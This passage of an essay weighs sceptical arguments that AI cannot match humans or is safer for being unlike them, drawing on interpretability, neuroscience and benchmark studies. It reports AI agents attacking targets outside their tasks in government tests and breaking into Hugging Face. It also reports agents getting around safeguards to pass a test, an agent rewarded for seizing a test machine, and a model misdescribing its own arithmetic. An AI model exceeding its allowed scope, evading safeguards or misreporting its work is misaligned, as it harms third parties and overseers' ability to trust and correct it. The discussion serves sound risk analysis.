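Landgrebe and Smith might say that complexity itself is essential. Simon answers that some digital systems may be complex in the required sense. While a neural network is training, its internal settings keep changing, and it can get stuck in one region of possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can produce output resembling a complex system's without becoming one. That may be true, but similar output is enough for performance equivalence, which is all the definition of superintelligence requires.

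### Training a system to perform

The most direct objection to (2) is that engineers do not model the brain when they train an AI system. They start with a program containing a great many adjustable numbers. They give it a task, measure how far its answer is from a good one, and change each number slightly so that the error falls. If θ stands for all the numbers and *L*(θ) for the error, one step of training is

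θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η∇*L*(θ<sub>old</sub>),

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the program may do the task well although nobody has worked out how a person does it. The formula needs a measure of success and something to practise on, but no description of a brain.

Simon cites a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith treat this as a limitation, because it means networks only fit curves to data. Simon considers it a remarkable achievement, since so many abilities can be described as turning inputs into outputs. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable network weights exist, not that training will find them or that the data will be good enough.

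Landgrebe and Smith have several answers to the objection. When Rapaport accused them of demanding a perfect copy of the mind, they replied that their argument does not depend on perfection, and that nobody knows how to imitate human intelligence at any level of exactness. They say that large language models compute the most likely continuation of a text without understanding it. They also deny that a system's output, however good, is evidence of intelligence. Like Searle's denial that Deep Blue played chess, this last answer has little bearing on whether a system is dangerous.

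Landgrebe has also faced the comparison with aircraft. According to *Show Notes for Episode 3* by worldbrainnoexperts, a podcast host suggested to him that "close enough" might still equal or surpass human abilities. Landgrebe holds that language models learn surface regularities and do not grasp meaning in open contexts. A system that misses the meaning of an unusual request may respond badly, but people would have to measure how often this happens, because they cannot deduce it from the premise that brains are complex.

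The best answer to the objection is Smith's point about data. A trained system needs examples that represent the situations it will meet, and complex surroundings do not supply them. This is a serious claim, and engineers have long known that systems can fail when conditions change. But it concerns the world the system acts in and would be just as strong if scientists had a perfect model of the brain, so it does not rely on the claim that nobody can model the human mind.

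To show that machines can never perform as well as people, the argument also has to explain how people manage when they too have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith say that humans evolved to cope with changing surroundings and are not computers, but this doesn't identify anything people achieve that a computer could not. A system can also learn by trial and error, using a score as feedback, as OpenAI's agents did, so it is not limited to imitating a fixed collection of human examples.

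In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith repeat that models can never fully capture natural systems such as the climate and the brain. Most of their critics could agree, but they deny that a machine must contain a full model of a brain to do what a brain does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She also argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, which is a reason for both sides to be cautious.

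### The argument from Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that human insight goes beyond anything a computer can do. They rely on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system derives statements from axioms by fixed rules, as a computer program can.

Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system *F* that can express ordinary arithmetic, a statement *G* that in effect means "*F* cannot prove *G*". If *F* could prove *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts *G*. So if *F* is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove *G*. This is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

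A person can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, although *F* cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose hold that people can do this for any consistent formal system. If so, no such system can prove everything a human mathematician can know, and the human mind is not a computer.

The argument depends on the claim that people can always see that *G* is true, which Simon thinks there are reasons to doubt. The reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To know that *G* itself is true, a person must first know that *F* is consistent. This may be easy for a short list of axioms about arithmetic, but perhaps nobody could tell whether a program complicated enough to imitate a mathematician is consistent. Human mathematicians also sometimes contradict themselves, so it isn't obvious that a program describing one of them would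 be consistent.

If the argument worked, it would rule out a computer that completely copied human mathematical insight. It would also rule out one that equalled people at every possible task, because recognising the truth of such statements would be an exception. But it would not prevent a computer from equalling or surpassing people at planning, persuasion or writing software, none of which is known to depend on this ability. Simon similarly argues, on Landgrebe and Smith's subject, that even if people have non-computable insight into *G*, dealing with the world around them might require only computable abilities.

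### The intractability proof

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof about learning human-like behaviour from data. They claim that machine learning would take impossibly long to find a computer program that behaves like a person, though they do not deny that such a program could exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with perfect data on what people do in different situations, who can use any learning method she likes. She wants only a program that behaves like a human in new situations noticeably more often than it would by chance. They prove that, given a standard assumption in computer science, no tractable method can always find such a program when one exists.

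A method is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. The time an intractable method needs typically grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. At *n* = 100, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 10,000, but 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to do that many.

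The key step is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would provide a fast solution to another. Here, the other problem is to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. Computer scientists had already shown that this is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. If the engineer had a fast way to learn human-like behaviour from any such data, she could use it to solve all of these problems quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

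Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction requires the engineer's method to work on whatever pattern of situations and responses the hard problem produces. Human behaviour has one particular pattern, or a limited range of them, which may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Guerzhoy also says that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for how each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

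Many problems are hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. Rapaport gives the example of the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method is fast for every list, but people still solve some versions of the problem. Predicting human behaviour may be similar, since language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that predicting text is a small part of human behaviour, and that success at one size does not show how the difficulty grows, which is the subject of their theorem. This is a fair answer, but it does not resolve Guerzhoy's objection, because somebody would still have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

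The proof is a theorem about arbitrary data, so it does not rule out a copy of human cognition or a system that performs as well as a human. If someone repaired it, it would rule out learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour, but a system could still achieve equal or better results by behaving differently. For instance, a chess program that learns by playing against itself is scored on winning, so its moves do not have to resemble a person's.

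### Forecasts and results

Smith has made forecasts specific enough to check. They matter because, if the impossibility is mathematical, machines should make no progress on some tasks, however much money and computing power companies use.

Smith and Landgrebe's prediction for 2025 was more accurate than Elon Musk's. In 2020 Musk said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. In response, the announcement of their book said that this would not happen by 2025 or ever. In April 2024 Musk predicted an AI smarter than the smartest person by 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that he was wrong, but Musk did not accept. The year 2025 ended without a system that clearly surpassed the smartest people at everything. This is evidence against Musk's timetable, but it is little evidence about what will happen later.

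Smith borrowed a list of tasks from Marcus, who had bet that AI would not manage them by the end of 2025. Most of them need a body, including driving reliably in a place the system has never seen, riding a mountain bike along forest trails, and babysitting in an unfamiliar home. These forecasts held up fairly well. Driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American cities in 2025, but mainly in areas their operators had already mapped, and nobody was hiring robots to babysit.

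Smith then added tasks of his own, including resolving disputes, managing a company, commanding a special forces squadron, reading medical scans to diagnose and treat disease, and everything that involves creativity. He said that narrow AI had not achieved "any sort of success" on these tasks, and he believed it never would.

The forecast about scans was already doubtful when he made it. In 2025, researchers running MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, reported that radiologists using AI had found 29 per cent more cancers than radiologists working in the usual way, with no significant rise in false alarms. The AI supported the radiologists and treated nobody, so the trial does not show that a machine can do a radiologist's whole job, but the result is clearly some sort of success.

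Language is a more important case for Landgrebe and Smith's theory, because they consider mastery of it both necessary and sufficient for AGI. In a study that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted by text with a person and a language model for five minutes. When the model had instructions to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that five minutes is short, and that a conversation has more possible continuations the longer it lasts. They would still need to explain why a system that, on their theory, lacks any adequate model of conversation does so well for five minutes, and how long a conversation can last before the system must fail.

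Creativity is harder to measure. Quanta Magazine's discussion with Mitchell covers recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics, and the earlier evidence on mathematical reasoning is consistent with them. Smith cannot easily dismiss these results on the grounds that mathematics, like chess, is a closed domain with rules that make every proof checkable. He thinks nobody can turn the personal side of science into rules, and he names the pure mathematician's fascination with pattern as an especially clear case of that personal side.

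None of these results refutes the claim that machines will never equal people at everything. But Landgrebe and Smith's theory did not predict which tasks machines would learn to do. Conversation and the climate are both complex systems by their definition, and machines have become useful at both. The tasks machines have been slowest to learn are mostly physical, and Smith notes this lag in robotics. It is not yet clear whether the cause lies in mathematics or in engineering.

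### Ruling the world without general intelligence

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Ragnar Fjelland (2024) accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible but rejects their conclusion that machines will never rule the world. He doubts that ruling the world takes general intelligence, citing the politicians of the past decade. He suggests, only partly as a joke, that they could fix their book by changing the title and removing the last page and the subtitle, "Artificial Intelligence without Fear".

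Fjelland mostly fears what relying on machines does to people. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing to Boston when the antenna of its satellite navigation system came out of position. The crew trusted the equipment for about thirty hours, missed the warning signs and ran onto a sandbank. Nobody was hurt. This danger differs from the one Bostrom describes because the machine has no plan of its own, but the accident shows that people can hand over control to a system with almost no intelligence.

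In the podcast, Landgrebe names surveillance, propaganda and military uses of AI as real dangers. He and Smith also expect narrow AI to keep improving at coding, industrial automation and missile defence. A machine wouldn't need every human ability to be dangerous. Rapaport observes that an AGI might rule the world even if it failed to understand a pun.

Simon also argues that, even if there are limits on how well any computer can deal with its surroundings, computers might be better than people at the tasks that matter for gaining power, as people are better than chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith reply that computers can outdo people at many tasks, but that seeking power requires a will, which no computer can have. They thus stop using mathematics to rule out such a machine and rely on a claim about motives, which faces the same objections as Searle's.

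## What existing AI systems show about ability without human likeness

If a machine had to resemble a human mind to be capable, AI systems would have become more capable only as they became more human-like. Researchers can test this on existing systems by tracing how a system arrives at an answer, comparing its internal activity with brain recordings, and checking whether it fails on the same problems as people.

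### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper usually adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, reports that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku instead works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which comes to about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

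The researchers found this by breaking the model's activity into "features", patterns that become active when the input has a particular property, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also became active in text with no explicit sum, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, which shows that it was using the feature to calculate the last digit of the year.

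When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1, but the researchers had found that it used the two paths. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add separately, because training rewarded right answers however the model reached them.

The method partly resembles how people add. Many people also know the sums of single digits by heart, often estimate, and can be wrong about how they reached an answer. In the same study, the model handled a medical question much as a doctor might. The patient was pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active before the model suggested asking about her vision. When the researchers suppressed those features,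 the model suggested asking about her appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. So one system can use a human-like method for one task and a different method for another, and a correct answer is not enough to tell which it used.

### Better at labelling pictures, worse as a model of the brain

Adding two-digit numbers is not a dangerous ability, and pocket calculators already do it. Vision is a harder test, and researchers have compared image-recognition programs with monkeys' brains for more than a decade. They show the same pictures to both. Let *x* be the activity of the units in one layer of the program, and *y* the response of one of the monkey's neurons. The researchers use some of the pictures to find weights *w* that make the prediction

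*ŷ* = *w* · *x*

as close to *y* as possible. The program's score is the correlation between *ŷ* and *y* on pictures they had set aside.

At first, object-recognition programs became more like the primate brain as they became more able. Engineers had trained them only to recognise objects, but they also predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that primates use for the same task, and the more accurate programs predicted it better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 programs on recordings from two monkeys and found that this trend had reversed, with further gains in accuracy making the predictions worse. One program that correctly labelled 74.3 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, predicted the neurons' activity as well as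 another that labelled 84.9 per cent. The most accurate programs relied heavily on the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually appear with faces.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that as programs improved to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, they explained more of the variation in the neurons' behaviour, reaching about half. Above that accuracy, better programs explained less. The team also tested hundreds of programs on a version of ImageNet that people had taken as well. On that test, 111 programs were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' behaviour no better than a program from 2019.

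They also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. As programs passed human accuracy, the parts they relied on became less like the ones people had marked, and included background textures and watermarks.

A program can be both accurate and humanlike. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six programs with an extra penalty for relying on parts of a picture other than those people had marked. These programs predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, and the trade-off with accuracy disappeared. But earlier programs had reached human accuracy without that penalty, so they did not need to be humanlike to be accurate.

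Comparing programs built by different teams makes it hard to tell what causes a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 programs themselves, varying their size and the number of pictures. They measured how well each program predicted neurons in four visual areas, and also how closely its mistakes resembled those of primates, for instance which objects it confused with one another. If *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations, the curves they fitted are

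neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*<sup>−0.16</sup>

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>.

A perfect score is 1. The curves give these values:

| Training computation *C* | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Gokce and Schrimpf found that with more computation, the programs' mistakes became steadily more like a primate's, but the match between the programs' internal activity and the primate's neurons leveled off below one half. Linsley's team reported that this match declined. Gokce and Schrimpf's result partly supports the other side, because the programs' behavior did become more primate-like as they grew.

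All these scores depend on how the researchers measure likeness. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. In most brain regions, several models with very different designs tied for the best score. On one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as or better than another person's brain did.

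The team then applied a stricter test. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A model that really matched a region should reproduce its pattern, but even top-ranked models often failed to. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can identify useful predictors of brain activity, but that claims about how the brain computes need stronger evidence. This weakens any conclusion drawn from a rise or fall in those scores, including the fall that Linsley's team found.

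### Language models and the brain

Early studies of language models suggested that larger, more capable models were also more brain-like. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the logarithm of a model's size and how well it predicted brain activity. But a larger model gives researchers more internal numbers to fit to the brain data, so its score may rise for that reason alone. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of this research, describes a study that corrected for this and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

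In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues picked the same number of units from every model, and size then no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the brain. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports a similar plateau in three families of models. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did worse than the rest, but those with 3 billion did about as well as those with 14 billion.

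AlKhamissi's team also followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models' resemblance to the human language network, a set of brain regions that respond specifically to language, peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The models had learned most of their grammar by then, but their scores on world knowledge and reasoning kept rising.

This does not prove that the models learned to reason differently from humans. People whose brain damage is confined to the language network can still reason and do mathematics, so human reasoning must rely on other brain regions. The models may have become more like those regions while their match with the language network stayed the same.

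Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, offer the broadest evidence that more capable AI systems tend to be more brain-like. They found a correlation between performance and similarity to the brain of 0.89 across 36 language models and 0.53 across 594 vision models. Among the vision models, accuracy therefore accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation in similarity. In the models they followed through training, similarity rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be "a necessary stepping stone" to greater ability.

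The measure of similarity used by Shen's team is open to question. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried it on language recordings, it scored real sentences and random strings of tokens about the same, and it rated untrained models above trained ones. Shen's team used data from people looking at photographs, so the objection may not fully apply to them. But even if similarity does come first, it might be needed only early on, since AlKhamissi's models kept improving long after their similarity had stopped rising.

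A correlation also cannot show that a model needs the similarity. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using brain scans of people reading stories. They trained three small language models to predict the scans badly while still predicting words well. Control models had the same training with the scans in shuffled order, so they lost nothing specific to the brain. On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall than the controls. The effect was clear for two of the three models. For the third, it fell just short of statistical significance with one set of stories and was inconsistent with the other.

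Merlin and Toneva's experiment shows that competent readers, whether human or machine, have to keep track of some of the same information, but not that they must do so in the same way. When a person reads a sentence about a dog, their brain activity carries information about dogs and about the sentence's grammar. Removing everything in a language model that helps to predict that activity will probably remove some of the model's information about dogs and grammar, and the model will then do worse on tests of both. This explanation assumes less than Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that a language model needs to match the brain to be competent at language.

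In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) compared 17 language models with the brain signals of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. They concluded that larger models with more context go through their computations in an order more like the brain's. This is better evidence that models and brains converge than a single similarity score, though two systems can take steps in the same order and still carry them out differently.

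### Do capable systems converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that because the same world produces both pictures and text, any system that learns enough from either will converge on a similar representation of that world. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they identified the other items that each model treated as most similar and counted how many the two models had in common. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much still to explain.

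If the hypothesis is right and extends to brains, capable machines would represent the world much as people do, and ability without human likeness would be rarer than the vision studies suggest. But this would not support the argument that machines are harmless because they cannot be like us. If the likeness comes from learning about the world, machines can acquire it without anyone copying a brain.

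A sceptic who uses convergence to argue against the risk has to claim that machines can become brain-like only up to a point and that their abilities stop growing there. The image programs are a counterexample for one ability, because their accuracy kept improving after their match with the visual cortex stopped improving. Nobody has run an equally good test for planning or persuasion.

### What the most capable systems can do

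The strongest AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than the models in these brain studies. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released its hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026.

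METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-4, released in March 2023, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR has too few tasks that long to give a more precise figure.

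The British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation is easier to attack than a defended network, but the attack on Hugging Face had already shown that such behaviour can affect real companies.

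These results show great ability, but they don't show whether the systems achieved it without becoming humanlike. The brain studies used models whose internal activity researchers could record, and the largest that Shen's team tested had 72 billion parameters. Someone could claim that GPT-6 Astra does well because it has become brain-like in ways nobody has measured. Most of the available evidence about how humanlike the strongest systems are comes from their behaviour, particularly their failures.

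### Failures that people do not share

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. Human amateurs could easily beat the program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by exploiting a situation that KataGo evaluates wrongly, in which stones forming a large ring are in danger of capture. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it to win 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. In 2024, a later team tried three ways of strengthening KataGo, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

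A human champion would notice the danger to the ring of stones, so KataGo's skill differs from a champion's in kind as well as amount, as we would expect of ability without human likeness. Sceptics can also take some comfort from the result, because a system that is superhuman on average may have weaknesses that ordinary people can exploit. But Wang's team found this weakness by training a program against KataGo over a very large number of games, and people facing a dangerous system might not have that opportunity.

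ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new, using small game-like environments with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that the best machine score was 0.5 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory of the game.

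The lower figure is fairer for comparing models, and it is still well below human scores on puzzles that people find manageable. The same model had solved nearly all of a set of mathematics problems that hardly anyone could answer. This uneven profile suggests that the model's abilities do not depend on one another as a person's do. The higher figure is a reason not to treat the gap as a fixed limit, since better supporting software closed nearly all of it.

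### Borrowed ability

Another objection is that language models are capable only because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so their ability derives from human ability and is not evidence of what an unhuman mind could do by itself. Much of this is true. GPT-6 Astra would know no mathematics if people had never written any down, and people already know the answers to the FrontierMath problems.

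KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, not by imitating human games, so a machine can surpass people at something without learning from their examples. But this kind of practice is easy in Go because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics and programming have some of the same advantages, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. Persuasion and long-term planning mostly lack these advantages, and human examples may matter much more for them.

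A model that borrows its knowledge from humans may still use it in its own way. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned about addition from human text but developed a method that the text did not describe. Borrowed knowledge can also exceed what any one person has, since nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what these models learn from. The objection is a reason to doubt that imitation alone will take machines far beyond the best humans, but it is no reason to think that a machine with borrowed skills is harmless.

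### Different but not superior

The writer Kevin Kelly accepts that machines will think differently from people, and sees this as a reason not to fear them. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), he argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be turned up like loudness. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but this does not make it more or less intelligent than a person overall. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

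Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialised one, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects many kinds of artificial minds, each better than people in some ways and worse in others.

Much of this fits the evidence, since KataGo and GPT-6 Astra are both uneven in the way Kelly describes. His claim about specialisation has held up less well, because one general model now does mathematics, programming and hacking at a high level. Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI improving exponentially. There is now some evidence, as METR found that the length of task the best systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kelly could fairly answer that this is only one of the many dimensions of intelligence he describes.

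*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and to Erik Hoel, who had developed the argument about trade-offs, accepts that no machine can be best at everything. The author's objection is that danger does not require it. Let *m<sub>i</sub>* be a machine's ability at task *i*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* the ability of the people who oppose it. Kelly denies that

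*m<sub>i</sub>* > *h<sub>i</sub>* for every task *i*.

The danger requires only that

*m<sub>i</sub>* > *h<sub>i</sub>* for every task *i* in some set *D*,

where *D* contains the tasks that matter for getting one's way in the world. Remembering acorns is presumably not in *D*, and planning, persuasion and breaking into computers probably are. The first statement can be false while the second is true. Kelly's argument counts against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, but a system could fall short of that definition and still be dangerous.

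Human trade-offs may also not apply to machines, according to the reply. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and survive infection, and its neurons could not be much smaller without starting to fire at random. Evolution shaped it largely for getting along in small groups. Engineers can drop these requirements and use the freed capacity for other abilities. Among people, different mental abilities tend to rise together, which would be surprising if strengthening one weakened the others.

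Kelly has two better answers. One is that nobody knows what is in *D*. If it includes a task at which machines remain poor, such as handling unfamiliar physical surroundings, a machine may still need people's help. The other is that success takes more than intelligence. Nobody could cure cancer by thinking about the existing data, Kelly points out, because the experiments take time and often give contradictory results. The reply concedes that getting and using physical materials could be the main limit on a young superintelligence. These obstacles could make a takeover slower or harder, but they come from what power requires, so they would apply equally to a machine that worked exactly like a human brain.

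### Beyond today's systems

One clear case of ability without human likeness would refute the claim that the two always go together, and the image programs come close to being one. It is much riskier to conclude that every ability is possible without human likeness. Labelling pictures, playing Go and solving mathematics problems all have right answers or clear winners, so engineers can train a system on them without knowing how people do them. Out-planning humanity would take years of action against people who adapt, with little feedback along the way. METR cannot yet measure tasks much longer than 16 hours, and no existing test comes close to measuring that kind of planning. Some ability it requires might depend on working like a brain.

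If so, progress would stall at that ability until engineers found out what was missing. They might then build it in, as Linsley's team did when they trained programs to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. The team did this by adding a term to the training formula and using a large collection of human judgements about pictures, without copying anyone's visual cortex.

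## Whether being unlike humans makes a powerful system safer

Suppose engineers can build a superintelligence, and it differs from people in the ways sceptics expect, with no evolutionary past and perhaps no inner life. Someone could still deny the risk by arguing that these differences would make it safe. Other writers think the same differences would make it more dangerous than a person of equal ability.

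### The wish to dominate

Pinker has made the best-known case for reassurance, but in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) he describes thinking as a kind of computation and accepts that a machine could in principle match and exceed the human mind. He doubts only that anyone will have enough economic reason to build such a machine.

In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that people's ability to reason comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because human intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process. He attributes those goals to a circuit in the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and says a machine designed by engineers need not have anything like it. Such a machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their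 ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He also compares it to a jet, which flies better than an eagle but which nobody expects to carry off cattle.

Other writers reason similarly. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct that AI never needed to evolve. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, worries that people who speculate about superintelligence without knowing any biology or psychology will project the goals of evolved creatures onto machines.

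Pinker is right that intelligence does not by itself bring ambition, as the orthogonality thesis implies, but instrumental convergence does not depend on ambition. He asks why an AI would ever want to disable its safeguards. One reason is to complete a task, as when the agents that broke into Hugging Face got around OpenAI's safeguards to pass a test.

Pinker also objects to stories about badly chosen goals, such as one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He thinks such stories refute themselves, because people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would test it first, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains would understand what its instructions meant. But an AI can understand what people want and still do something else. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway. Testing is good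 advice, but that attack happened during a test.

In 2026 Pinker argued about this with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that the dangers of AI are real but thinks that predictions of doom may be counterproductive. He also repeats his view that every intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. Even if Alexander is right, this does not affect Pinker's argument about motives, which already assumes a superhumanly intelligent machine.

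Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety challenges Pinker more directly, arguing that natural selection is already acting on AI systems through ruthless competition in the market. In a talk advertised on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the speaker answers that domestication is a better comparison, because people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient and can select AI systems for similar traits. The speaker concedes that this would no longer hold if people let AI systems "go feral" and evolve blindly.

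Much of what AI companies do can fairly be compared to domestication, but breeders can select only for traits they notice. OpenAI's training rewarded an agent for taking control of a test machine, a behavior nobody was trying to produce.

### A machine that believes it feels nothing

Erik Hoel wants engineers to deliberately make AI less like people. His *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* describes how to build systems that theories of consciousness could hardly apply to. His extreme case is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with an output. A table that could hold an intelligent conversation would have to be astronomically large, but it would only find the matching entry and return it.

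Most theories of consciousness depend on what happens inside a system, and almost nothing happens inside a lookup table. A theory on which the table is conscious would have to rely on behaviour alone. Hoel thinks such theories are untestable, trivial or absurd. Dreamers and locked-in patients, for example, are a problem for them because these people are conscious but can do very little. Hoel therefore suggests making existing neural networks more like lookup tables. He also suggests breaking up whatever might bind an experience together, and removing the features that consciousness requires according to popular theories.

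Hoel expects most of the safety benefit to come from what the AI believes about itself. If it has good reason to think it is not conscious, it has no interests of its own to set against ours. Hoel imagines such a system reasoning that it should comply with being shut down, since shutdown does not matter to something that feels nothing. It would also have no reason to think that machines deserve to replace humanity. He is particularly worried about an AI that considers itself conscious and concludes, from a moral theory such as utilitarianism, that its own welfare outweighs everyone else's. Such an AI might kill people as a result of following its ethics correctly.

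Some of the benefit would come from how people treat AI. If everyone knew that AI was not conscious, they would have little reason to give it legal rights, and Hoel thinks that giving it rights would soon lead to people losing power.

Hoel admits that problems of alignment and safety would remain. An AI that improved itself might learn to deceive people without being detected. It might become too capable for even basic methods of control to work, and people could still use it for terrible purposes.

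These concessions matter because Hoel wants a modified network to keep the original's behaviour, at least approximately. Two systems that behave the same way are equally dangerous, whatever is inside them. Any improvement in how the system itself behaves has to come from its new belief, which will change what it does only if its goals depend on who is conscious. Convincing Bostrom's pi-calculating machine that it has no feelings would not give it a reason to accept being shut down. Hoel's proposal would work best on an AI that already thinks about morality much as people do.

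Training a model to deny that it is conscious would not be enough for Hoel either. He wants the model's belief that it isn't conscious to be justified, and cites a concern that training a model to say this without good grounds could encourage deception. He reports that a test of three popular families of language models found that none believed they were conscious, but he thinks such beliefs depend heavily on training and on what people happen to think about the question.

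### Empathy and other restraints

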